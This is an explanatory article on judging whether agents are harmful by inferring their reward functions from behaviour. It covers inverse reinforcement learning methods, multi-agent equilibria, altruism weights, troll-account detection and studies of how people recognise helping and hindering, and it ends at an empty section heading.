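# Detecting harmful agents from their inferred rewards

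## What does it mean to judge an agent by its inferred rewards?

Judging an agent by its inferred rewards means using a record of its actions to work out what it was trying to achieve, then deciding whether that aim is harmful to others. The agent may be a person, an animal, a social-media account or a computer program. The approach comes from machine learning and draws on game theory and psychology. It is useful when nobody can look up an agent's aims or rely on the agent's own account of them.

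Two cooks share a pot, and one keeps standing between her colleague and the pot. She may be hostile and want her colleague's dish to fail. She may be hurrying to finish her own dish and not care who is waiting. Or she may be new and mistakenly think she should stand there. Her colleague loses the same few minutes in each case. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) simulated a similar kitchen, where cooks can pass each other ingredients or block the pot. They call it "dangerously simplistic" to assume that actions directly reflect an agent's personal rewards, because a wish to help, harm or manipulate can produce the same behaviour.

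An observer who sees the path blocked once can't tell which of the three explanations is right. Watching a hundred shifts makes it easier, because the hurried cook probably leaves the pot once her dish is done, the hostile cook stays for as long as her colleague needs the pot, and the confused cook stands there even when nobody wants to cook. Reward inference is a formal version of this reasoning.

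### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses between actions. When there are several agents, each is labelled i. At each moment, an agent faces a situation s and takes an action a. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in situation s. If the cook steps in front of the pot three out of four times when her colleague walks towards it, then π(block | colleague approaching) = 0.75.

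A demonstration is a record of the situations the agent was in and the actions it took, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The term comes from research on teaching machines by example, where researchers usually call the observed agent the "expert", as in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). In detection, the agent usually isn't demonstrating anything on purpose and may not be an expert. The record could be camera footage or a log of posts.

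The reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to each combination of situation and action according to how much the agent values it. These numbers formally represent the agent's aims, rather than anything it receives. One chef in Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen has an intrinsic reward (what the chef values for its own sake) of 1 for delivering a dish and 0 for everything else. A hostile chef's reward function would also assign positive numbers to situations in which her colleague loses out.

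In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with a set of demonstrations D and infers R̂, an estimate of the reward function that best explains them.

With a single agent, the observer can treat the rest of the world as scenery. With two cooks that no longer works, because whether it is worth walking to the pot depends on what the other cook is about to do. A Markov game is a model in which several agents act in a shared, changing situation and each has its own reward function:

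G = (S, A₁…Aₙ, P, R₁…Rₙ, γ)

S is the set of situations, Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, and P is the probability of each next situation given what every agent just did. Rᵢ is agent i's reward function, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from recordings of foraging animals and explains why the model has to include several agents. An animal that approaches a shared resource may want the resource, or may be responding to what it expects another animal to do there.

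### From choices to numbers

The observer needs some assumption about how an agent's values turn into actions. Assuming that the cook always takes the best action is too strict, because one slip would then rule out a reward function that explains everything else she did. The usual assumption is the softmax choice rule, under which an agent picks better actions more often. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning:

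π(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a), the value of an action, is the reward it brings now plus the discounted rewards the agent can expect afterwards. The sum runs over every action a′ available to the agent, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses completely at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity it always takes the best action (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

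Suppose an agent picks action A 75% of the time and action B 25% of the time. Dividing the rule for A by the rule for B cancels the sum and leaves 0.75 / 0.25 = exp(β × (Q(A) − Q(B))). Taking logarithms gives

Q(A) − Q(B) = (1/β) × ln 3

At β = 1 the agent therefore values A more than B by ln 3, or about 1.10.

The 1.10 is only the difference between the two values, so adding 10 to both would leave the behaviour unchanged. It also depends on β. The same 75% implies a difference of 0.55 at β = 2 and 2.20 at β = 0.5, so the observer can't tell from the percentage alone whether the agent is following a mild preference consistently or a strong one erratically. A difference in value also isn't necessarily a difference in immediate reward, because value includes rewards that come later. The cook may walk to the pot because of a dish she will deliver ten steps later, or because of a dish her colleague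 will then fail to deliver. To infer rewards from values, the observer also needs to know or estimate what tends to follow each action.

Pitis gives a short argument for using an exponential rather than some other increasing function, the first step of which goes back to the psychologist Luce. The argument assumes that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and that the better action always gets the higher probability. With three actions, the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C must equal the odds of A against C. The function that turns differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. The argument is sound, but Pitis offers it as a standard for how an agent should choose, and a detector needs a description of how agents actually choose, which is an empirical matter.

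The softmax choice rule has a known weakness, which *LESS is More* (2020) calls the duplicates problem. Suppose the cook doesn't care whether she goes to the pot or the counter, and goes to each half the time. There are two nearly identical routes to the pot, and the observer lists them as separate actions, so the record shows the counter at 50% and each route to the pot at 25%. At β = 1, the rule implies that she values the counter ln 2, or about 0.69, more than either route. She has no such preference, and the difference appears only because the observer listed the two routes separately.

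Systematic habits also make rewards harder to infer. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) separates noise, which is random variation in choices, from bias, which pushes choices the same way each time. The softmax choice rule accounts for noise but not bias. A cook who always heads for whatever is nearest has a bias, and an observer who relies on the rule alone will mistake it for a preference.

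### The four steps of detection

A detector of this kind records an agent's behaviour, infers the agent's rewards from it, judges whether those rewards are harmful to others, and flags the agent if they are. In *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020) applied these steps to Twitter accounts from the time of the 2016 US presidential election. The US Congress had identified some of these accounts as belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" whose staff posted propaganda under false identities.

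The researchers recorded, in order, what each account did (post, repost, reply to or mention someone, or stay silent) and how other users responded (with a repost, with a reply or mention, or not at all). The four kinds of action and three kinds of feedback make twelve possible pairs, and the researchers used each account's sequence to estimate how rewarding each pair seemed to be for that account. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases, then used these estimates to sort the accounts into trolls and ordinary users.

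Each step can go wrong by itself. The record may leave out the situation that would have explained the behaviour, and the inference may pick the wrong reward function among several that fit. For the judging step, somebody has to supply a standard for "harmful", because no amount of data on the cook will define it. Whether the colleague lost anything is a separate question, since a harmful motive can occur without a harmful outcome, and vice versa. Flagging then needs a threshold, which depends on how bad it is to accuse a hurried cook compared with missing a hostile one.

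### Why look at motives at all?

A much simpler alternative is to write a list of bad acts and flag anyone who commits one. A rule like "Don't stand in front of the pot when someone is waiting" is easy to check without a theory of what the cook wants, and she can dispute the charge by pointing to the footage.

The list stops working when the kitchen changes. Suppose the owner installs a second pot. The hurried cook will use whichever pot is free and stop being a problem. The hostile cook will look for another way to delay her colleague, perhaps at the serving hatch, which the list doesn't cover. An observer who has inferred her reward function correctly can predict that she will do this. Arora and Doshi credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying point that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

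*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) also argues that behaviour alone will rarely reveal an agent's whole strategy, because most games allow far too many strategies and agents have reasons to disguise the one they follow. It often helps more to understand the causes of the behaviour, including the agent's preferences, beliefs and private information. The paper adds that agents with conflicting interests may misrepresent their preferences too, so judging agents by their motives instead of their acts doesn't get rid of the disguise problem.

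Real accounts provide some evidence that actions can be uninformative. Before trying reward inference, Luceri and colleagues sorted the Twitter accounts into five groups by their sequences of actions. Trolls made up between 13.8% and 17.1% of the accounts in four groups and 5% in the fifth, so knowing an account's group was little help in identifying trolls. The classifier that used inferred rewards did separate them from other users. But this isn't a clean test of motives against actions. The grouping used only each account's actions, while the reward method also used other users' responses. The classifier was also trained on labelled trolls, whereas the grouping used no labels. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from inferring rewards.

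The case for judging an agent by its motives depends on inferring those motives correctly and on their not changing. An observer who mistakes a cook's hurry for hostility will wrongly expect sabotage and may treat the cook unfairly.

### What to compare an inferred reward with

An inferred reward function is a table of numbers, and an observer has to compare it with something else to call it harmful. There are four candidates for this comparison.

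The most direct standard for judging an agent's inferred reward is other agents' welfare. Villin and Dimitrakakis split each agent's reward into what it values for itself and a weight on what the others value, the altruism level. An agent with a negative weight gains when others lose, which comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by hostility. This standard is demanding, however, because the observer must also work out what every other agent values.

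Luceri and colleagues instead compare an agent with known offenders. The observer doesn't have to define harm, because Congress had already labeled the trolls. But the classifier detects only resemblance to those offenders. A harmful agent that uses new methods may go undetected, and a harmless one may be flagged because it shares some incidental trait with them. For example, the trolls stood out partly because they kept posting regardless of feedback from non-trolls, and many sincere campaigners presumably do the same.

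An observer can also compare an agent's behaviour with its own past. Oh and Iyengar (2020), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward function from an agent's sequence of actions, treat it as that agent's normal pattern, and test whether new behaviour fits. Their method is Bayesian. It tracks a range of plausible reward functions, which lets it attach a confidence level to each anomaly score. It needs no examples of offenders, but it detects change, which may or may not be harmful. It would miss a cook who was hostile from her first day and flag one who suddenly started helping everybody.

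Finally, the observer can judge the agent against a norm. Dafoe and colleagues describe norms as informal, decentralised institutions that give a group its social structure. A kitchen might have the norm that whoever carries a hot pan goes first. A detector using this norm would check whether the cook's inferred reward function gives it any weight when breaking it would be convenient. Norms are useful when people disagree about who was harmed. However, a cook can break a norm without hurting anybody, or deliberately slow a colleague down by following every kitchen rule exactly.

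The choice of standard affects which of the three cooks we flag. If we compare their rewards with others' welfare, we flag only the hostile cook. The hurried cook passes because she puts no weight on her colleague either way. If we use a norm about giving way, we flag both the hostile cook and the hurried one. If we compare each cook with her own past, we might flag only the confused cook, provided she worked sensibly at her old station and the others have always behaved like this.

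### Where the idea comes from

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the inverse problem and suggested that it might provide models of human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first methods for solving it. They had two uses in mind, passing on skilled behaviour to an apprentice and finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising, and detection developed from the second.

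Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions usually fit the same policy, a problem the field has faced ever since. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere gives an agent no reason to prefer any action, so it is consistent with any behavior, hostile or not. They proposed choosing, from the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward function reflects the agent's actual aims.

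Their agent acted alone, although the theory of Markov games, which have several agents, was already decades old by then. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) lists attempts to infer rewards in games from 2007 onwards. Rewards are more ambiguous with several agents than with one. Zhang and colleagues note that in general-sum games, where one agent's gain need not be another's loss, demonstrations cannot single out the true rewards without further assumptions. They settle for finding one reward function per agent such that the recorded actions score better than the alternatives.

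## How are the rewards of interacting agents inferred?

An observer infers an agent's rewards by proposing a reward function, working out the policy it implies, comparing that policy with the demonstrations, and adjusting the reward function until the two match. For a single agent, the main obstacle is computing time. When several agents interact, the observer must assume something about how they respond to one another to work out any agent's policy, and different assumptions can lead to different inferred rewards.

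### Fitting one agent's rewards

A cook who works alone goes to the pot 75% of the time and to the counter 25% of the time. The observer sets the reward for the counter at 0 and proposes a reward of w for the pot, starting with w = 0. Under the softmax choice rule with β = 1, she should go to the pot half the time. She actually goes more often, so the observer raises w by the shortfall, 0.25. The prediction rises to 56%, which is still 0.19 too low, so w goes up to 0.44, and so on. The corrections shrink as w approaches ln 3, the same answer that taking logarithms of these percentages gave directly.

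Real records contain many steps, so the observer usually describes them by features, which are things one can count, such as dishes delivered or steps spent next to the pot. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and the observer has to find the weights, θ. Each round of the loop changes them by

θ ← θ + α × (feature counts in the demonstrations − feature counts under the proposed rewards)

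where α sets the size of the step. If the proposed rewards would have the cook deliver three dishes per shift and she delivers five, the weight on delivering goes up.

This update comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the likelihood behind it:

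p(τ | R) = (1/Z) × p(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σ R(sₜ, aₜ))

The terms p(s₀) and P cover the starting situation and how the world responds to each action. The exponential makes a sequence of actions more likely the more reward it collects in total. Z is the sum of all this over every possible sequence, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and dropping the parts that don't depend on R, the observer looks for the reward function that maximises

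(average total reward of the demonstrations) − log Z

log Z increases with the rewards of the sequences the agent could have chosen but didn't, so a reward function scores well only if it favours what the agent did over the alternatives. Without log Z, the observer could improve the fit by giving every sequence an enormous reward. "Maximum entropy" means that the observer picks the most spread-out distribution of behaviour that matches the recorded feature counts, which avoids assuming regularities that nobody saw.

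Z also takes the most computation. A cook with six possible actions at each of 50 steps has 6⁵⁰ possible action sequences, or about 8 × 10³⁸. The observer can compute Z exactly in small problems by working backwards from the last step, but has to estimate it from samples in large ones.

Maximum-entropy inference ends with one reward function. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, the observer keeps a probability for every candidate:

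P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how plausible the reward function R was before anyone looked at the demonstrations D, and P(D | R) is how likely those demonstrations are if R is correct. Suppose a cook stays by the pot after finishing her dish. The candidates are again hostility, hurry and confusion, where confusion would look like a reward for standing there. The observer starts with probabilities of 5%, 80% and 15%, and thinks hostile, hurried and confused cooks would linger like this 80%, 10% and 50% of the time. One sighting changes the probabilities to 21%, 41% and 38%. A second, independent sighting changes them to 41%, 10% and 48%. Hurry now looks unlikely, but hostility and confusion are still close.

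These probabilities help a detector because whoever sets the threshold for flagging can see how uncertain the verdict is. They also depend on the observer's starting probabilities. If the observer had started with 1% for hostility and 84% for hurry, the same two sightings would leave hostility at only 12%. Villin and Dimitrakakis extend the Bayesian approach to several agents to separate their intrinsic rewards from their altruism levels.

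### What changes when others act too

Now the cook's colleague comes back. The pot is worth 1 to the cook if it is free and 0 if her colleague is using it, while the counter is always worth 0.4. If she expects him at the pot half the time, going there is worth 0.5 on average and she should go. If she expects him there 80% of the time, it is worth 0.2 and she should use the counter. In general, agent i's value for an action is an average over what the others might do:

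Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i stands for everyone except agent i.

An observer inferring one agent's rewards doesn't always need to model the others as agents. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a stock market. With many traders, individual moves tend to cancel out, so it is reasonable to treat everyone else as background noise. When a few traders dominate, as they did in cryptocurrency at the time, each has to consider what the others will do. The observer then needs a solution concept, which is an assumption about how the agents' policies relate to each other. Lin and colleagues point out that the observer has to know the solution concept in advance, because the agents' actions don't reveal it.

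The best-known solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

A game can have several Nash equilibria, which makes it hard for an observer to test a guess about the agents' rewards. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a crossing and each either swerves or goes straight. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they crash and get −10 each. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and in the third, each driver independently goes straight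 10% of the time. An observer who proposes exactly the right rewards therefore gets three predictions and doesn't know which one to compare with the drivers' recorded behavior.

Nash equilibrium also assumes that agents never make mistakes, so a single mistake by either driver can give the whole record a probability of zero. For this reason, Yu and colleagues consider it a poor basis for inferring the rewards of imperfect agents. Bergerson adds that it requires agents to know a great deal about one another and never reason badly, which doesn't describe people.

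In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, every agent follows the softmax choice rule, with Q̄ᵢ, the average over what the others do, as the value of each action. Every action then has some probability, so a mistake makes the record less likely but not impossible. As β grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The observer can also take one agent at a time, first estimating how often the others take each action and then calculating the differences between agent i's values from the odds of agent i's actions, as with a single agent.

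A reward function can have more than one quantal response equilibrium, although Villin and Dimitrakakis give uniqueness as another reason for preferring this concept. The equilibrium is unique in two-player zero-sum games, the setting in which *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* uses the concept to recover rewards, but not in games in general. At β = 1, Chicken still has three. In one, both drivers go straight 22% of the time. In another, one driver goes straight 72.7% of the time and the other 0.2%, and the third is the same with the drivers swapped. An observer who starts from the record of the drivers' choices can see which equilibrium they are playing, and can correctly infer from the bold driver's odds that the value difference between going straight and swerving is ln(72.7/27.3) = 0.98. But an observer who computes the equilibrium from each proposed reward function still has to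 choose among several.

### Freezing the other agents or solving the game

Fu and colleagues infer each agent's rewards separately, which avoids computing an equilibrium. They estimate every agent's policy from the record, then fit one agent's rewards at a time, holding the other agents' policies fixed and treating them as part of the environment. They prove that the recorded behaviour is approximately a Nash equilibrium under the resulting rewards, as long as the single-agent method reproduces behaviour well. Errors in the estimated policies carry over, and in the worst-case bound their effect grows in proportion to the number of agents and to 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes that part of the bound a hundred times larger.

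Lin and colleagues assume a solution concept before inferring the rewards. For two players, they write down the conditions that rewards must meet for the observed policies to be an equilibrium of the assumed kind, and then choose among the rewards that qualify. They do this for five solution concepts. Two are special Nash equilibria, one adversarial and one in which both players get their best possible payoff by coordinating. The other three assume that the players maximise their combined payoff, either freely or subject to an equilibrium condition. These three need care when the aim is to detect hostility, because they rule out much of what the inference is meant to find. For example, an observer who assumes that two cooks are maximising their combined payoff has to explain a blocked pot as something that helps the team.

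Yu and colleagues extended maximum-entropy inference to several agents, using an equilibrium concept related to quantal response equilibrium. In their model, the agents take turns revising their actions, each following the softmax choice rule given the others' current actions, and the predicted behaviour is the pattern this process settles into. The joint likelihood of that pattern is too hard to compute, so they replace it with the product of each agent's likelihood given the others' actions. To fit the rewards, they train two programs against each other for each agent. The first produces behaviour, and the second learns to distinguish it from the demonstrations, using a score that contains the reward estimate. The method, MA-AIRL, assumes that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium, and it needs a simulator for training the programs that produce behaviour. In a simulated chase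 where an adversary tries to keep an agent from its target, the average correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.69, which leaves about half the variation in the true rewards unexplained. The average correlation was 0.45 for an earlier method that only aimed to imitate.

### Agents who are still getting to know each other

People working together for the first time are unlikely to have reached an equilibrium. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) models agents who don't know each other's goals at the start. The observer lists profiles, which are reward functions a teammate might plausibly have. At each step of the record, the observer uses Bayes' rule to work out what each agent would by then believe about the other. The observer then infers each agent's rewards using maximum-entropy inference, with a simulated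 teammate who behaves as the agent would have expected at that step.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated rescue missions of 25 steps each, in which a medic and an explorer had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. The results depended heavily on the profiles. When the observer assumed that each agent believed its teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the inferred weights never settled. When the list left out the true profile but included one focused on the task and one focused on helping, the inferred rewards reproduced the team's behaviour well. A detector that assumes the wrong beliefs for an agent can therefore infer the wrong rewards.

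### Learning values directly

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAMQL, a method that infers rewards without training two programs against each other. MAMQL learns the averaged values Q̄ᵢ for each agent, assuming that the agent follows the softmax choice rule on them. It then subtracts the discounted value of what comes next, which leaves the immediate reward, averaged over what the other agents do.

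The researchers tested MAMQL in three simulations. In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems worth 6 points to each agent, which they can only collect if both are standing on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup and both get 10 points when either of them delivers it. In the third, four cars cross an intersection, gaining 2 points for arriving and losing 4 for a collision. Haynam and colleagues trained agents with each method and measured how many points they earned, averaged over 1,000 runs:

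| Method | Gems (each agent) | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that provided the demonstrations | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, extended to several agents | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Copying actions without inferring rewards | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

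MAMQL builds on IQ-Learn, a single-agent method. MAMQL nearly matched the demonstrators in Gems and at the intersection, but earned only 54% of their points in Overcooked. It needed 4,000 to 13,000 practice episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the extended IQ-Learn and 100,000 for MA-AIRL. The amount of demonstration data is less clear, because the researchers give it in steps in one place and in episodes in another.

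The points an agent earns measure how well it imitates the demonstrators, but detecting harmful agents requires accurate inferred rewards. Haynam and colleagues also compared inferred with true rewards during training, and report a squared error for MAMQL 3 to 300 times smaller than for the alternatives. In Gems, agents trained with the extended IQ-Learn went only for purple gems, while those trained with MAMQL also picked up their own gems on the way, which the task rewards. Someone judging the demonstrators by the IQ-Learn agents would have thought them more devoted to the joint goal than they were. All the demonstrators were programs, so the tests didn't cover human biases.

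As tested, MAMQL also needs fresh practice runs, which an observer with only camera footage can't provide. The newest of these methods, by Zhang and colleagues, works from a fixed recording. It describes each agent by a list of weights on features of the situation and keeps those preferences separate from the agent's beliefs about what the others will do. They report that it beat the alternatives they tried on simulated tasks with a fixed set of actions. On recordings of foraging animals, it inferred different rewards for leaders and followers. To fill in the beliefs, the method assumes that each agent predicts the others about as well as one could from the recording. If a cook avoids the pot because he wrongly expects it to be busy, the method would therefore infer that he doesn't much like using it.

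### Rewards that fit the behaviour but not the motive

Fu and colleagues tested their method on Chicken, using demonstrations in which one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. The inferred rewards reproduced this behavior perfectly. They gave the first driver 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other driver did, and gave the second driver −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight. Under these rewards, the first driver prefers to swerve and the second prefers to go straight, so their interests don't conflict. The rewards don't capture the conflict in the original game, or the fact that the first driver swerves only because she would otherwise crash.

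The error comes from treating the other agent's behavior as fixed. The second driver never swerves in the record, so the record doesn't show what the first driver would do if he did. Under her true rewards she would go straight and take the point, but if the inferred rewards were right she would still swerve. Someone who judged her motives from the inferred rewards would think she swerved out of courtesy rather than because she was intimidated, and would see nothing objectionable in the driver who intimidated her.

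MAMQL has a similar problem because it recovers rewards averaged over the other agents' actions. With two cooks and six actions each, one cook's reward function has 36 entries for every situation, one for each pair of actions, but the averages supply only six constraints. Hostility could easily go undetected. For example, the averages may not show whether a cook values blocking the pot only when her colleague wants to use it, because that depends on the rewards for specific pairs of actions.

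The rescue missions show that inferred weights can mislead even when the resulting behaviour looks right. The medic's true weights were 0.63 for evacuating victims and 0.03 for waiting. Wu and colleagues' method, working without the true profile, inferred 0.28 and 0.26. Agents with the inferred rewards evacuated 2.66 victims per mission, close to the original agents' 2.94. Yet the inferred weights imply that the medic values waiting almost as much as evacuating victims. She waits because she needs the explorer's help to evacuate anyone, but the method partly treats waiting as a goal in itself. A detector that makes the same mistake could wrongly judge a cook waiting by the pot to be harmful.

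Fu and colleagues also measured what happens when the other agents change. They inferred the rewards of a bidder in simulated four-player auctions, then lowered how much the other three bidders valued the item. A bidder acting on rewards from a flexible neural network earned 87% of the best achievable payoff against the original rivals and 79% against the new ones. Repeating the old bidding strategy earned 83% against the new rivals, but results varied enough between runs that the two approaches are hard to rank. Inferred rewards are supposed to be useful because they still apply when circumstances change, but here they showed no clear advantage over repeating the old strategy.

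When Fu and colleagues instead assumed that the bidder wants the item, dislikes paying, and differs from other bidders only in how much it values the item, the payoff against the new rivals rose to 99% of the best achievable. The record was enough to determine that one unknown value. This works because the simulated bidders did have rewards of that form. Some real bidders push up the price just to make a rival pay more, and an observer who could adjust only the valuation would mistake such a bidder for one that values the item highly.

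## How can hostility be told apart from self-interest?

An observer can tell hostility from self-interest by checking whether an agent's behaviour changes when others stand to lose more while its own gain stays the same. A selfish agent will behave as before, while a hostile one will be more eager to act. To apply this test to a record of behaviour, the observer needs a model in which agents can care about what happens to others. Such a model can represent a bidder who pushes up the price just to make a rival pay more, but it also means that spite, as well as wanting the item, could explain any eager bidding.

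### The altruism level

The altruism level, λ, is the weight an agent puts on others' intrinsic rewards relative to its own. With one other agent around, the agent acts on

own intrinsic reward + λ × the other's intrinsic reward

Suppose a cook values finishing her dish at 1, her colleague values finishing his at 1, and λ is the weight she puts on his reward. If both finish, the evening is worth 1.5 to her at λ = 0.5, 1 at λ = 0, and 0 at λ = −1, the same as if neither finished. If λ is below −1, she would give up her own dish to spoil his.

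The idea goes back to the altruism scale that Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966, which Villin and Dimitrakakis describe as a continuum from antagonism through pure self-interest to concern for others. Later questionnaires measure something similar. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* describes a test with 24 scenarios that distinguishes four orientations. An individualistic person maximises her own outcome (λ = 0), a cooperative person maximises the joint outcome (λ = 1), an altruistic person maximises only the other's outcome (the limit as λ goes to infinity), and a competitive person maximises her own outcome minus the other's (λ = −1). A negative λ means that an agent acts as if others' losses were gains, but it doesn't reveal the motive. A cook with λ = −1 might want to win, or she might enjoy watching her colleague fail.

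In a questionnaire or an economic game, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so people's choices reveal fairly directly the weight they put on another person's welfare. Nobody sets the payoffs in a kitchen, so the observer has to infer what the cook wants, what her colleague wants and how much she cares about him, all from the same record.

### Helpers and hinderers

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), used a weight of this kind to model how people recognise helping and hindering. A large agent and a small agent move around a maze that contains a flower and a tree. The small agent wants to reach one of them. The large agent can push the small one around, and in half of the scenarios it can also push a boulder. It either wants an object for itself or has a social goal, in which case its reward is

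ρ × (the reward it expects the small agent to get) − (its own cost of moving)

A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer a negative one. Because the formula contains no terms for particular actions or objects, the same reward can lead a helper to push the small agent towards the flower, clear the boulder out of its way or step aside, depending on the maze.

The model infers the large agent's goal by combining Bayes' rule with the softmax choice rule at β = 2. In one scenario, the large agent walks over the flower's and the tree's squares, which fits both wanting an object and having a social goal. In the eighth frame, it moves down and blocks the small agent's path, and hindering becomes the most probable explanation.

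Twenty adults watched 24 such scenarios, each cut off at four different points, and said what they thought the large agent was after. The planning model's predictions correlated with their average judgments at 0.83 overall, at 0.86 for helping and at 0.81 for hindering. Ullman and colleagues also built a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, with no reasoning about goals. It reached 0.77, even though they had fitted it directly to the participants' answers. They had also chosen ranges for the planning model's parameters that suited the scenarios. Both models' scores measure agreement with people's opinions, so a detector that reproduced people's prejudices about who is hostile would also score well.

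An agent's motive for blocking another can stay ambiguous under such a model. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model with a robot and a walking cube of cheese. The robot can want a floor tile for itself, and it also weights the cheese's reward at −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3. In one animation, the robot blocks the cheese by moving onto the green tile. It may be trying to hinder the cheese, or it may want the tile and not care about the cheese.

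Chandra and colleagues then used a program to search for an animation that made the hindering obvious. In that animation, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks its way to the green tile without ever stepping on the tile, so self-interest no longer explains where the robot is standing. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times more likely to identify the relationship between two characters correctly when the program had designed the animation than when the characters simply pursued their goals. Real agents have no reason to make their motives easy to read, so an observer should expect records more like the ambiguous animation.

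### Physical limits and personal distance

An agent that fails to help may be too weak to help, or may not have seen that anyone needed it. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, included both possibilities in a set of 500 short simulated videos. Each shows two agents with limited vision and different strengths, moving among walls and objects. Leaving aside the cost of acting, an agent's reward is

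(1 − |α|) × (progress on its own goal) + α × (progress on the other's goal)

where α is −1, 0 or 1. An agent with α = 0 pursues its own goal. At 1 or −1 its own goal drops out, and it does nothing but help or hinder.

The inference method, SIMPLE, estimates both agents' goals, attitudes and strengths, simulates what would happen, and compares the simulation with the video. It revises the estimate where the two differ most. On 100 test videos, it correctly classified the agents' relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial 88% of the time and identified their goals 87% of the time. People scored 99% and 97%. Two neural networks that learned from the videos without simulating any planning got 77% and 61% of the relationships right, and fewer than half of the goals.

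The 88% doesn't measure how well SIMPLE separates hostility from self-interest, because Netanyahu and colleagues label a pair of agents "adversarial" both when one is hindering the other and when they merely have conflicting goals, such as moving the same object to different places. Two cooks who both need the only pot would count as adversarial even if neither wished the other harm.

*PHASE* also has no agents with mixed motives. A cook who mostly wants to finish her dish and slightly enjoys delaying her colleague would need an α between −1 and 0.

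Hostility and self-interest aren't the only explanations for keeping away from someone. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add a cost that depends on how close two people are:

cost of an action = effort + risk × (1 − I)ᵏ

I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 for a formal one to 1 for a very close one. Risk is the degree to which an action exposes people to each other, as when two people bite from the same burrito. k sets how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. Under this model, a cook who walks across the kitchen for a clean spoon when her colleague's is within reach may find it awkward to share one with someone she hardly knows, even though she may look unfriendly.

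In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories about pairs of people and judged what the two wanted, how much effort the alternatives would have taken, or how close they were. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.991 when participants knew the relationship and inferred how much the pair wanted the food, and at 0.987 when they inferred the relationship instead. The correlation was 0.988 in stories about other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a blanket or an unlocked phone. Participants' judgments varied with the relationship, but a version of the model without the discomfort term gave almost the same predictions for every relationship. These correlations are based on averages, which usually makes them higher than correlations with individual judgments, and they again measure agreement with people's opinions.

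Chen and colleagues distinguish intimacy from valuing someone's welfare, since coworkers can care a great deal about each other's success and still keep a formal distance. Their model treats the pair as a single planner, so it can't represent one member harming the other. It is still useful to a detector, because an observer who leaves out discomfort may count ordinary reserve as evidence of a low λ.

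### Why one partner is not enough

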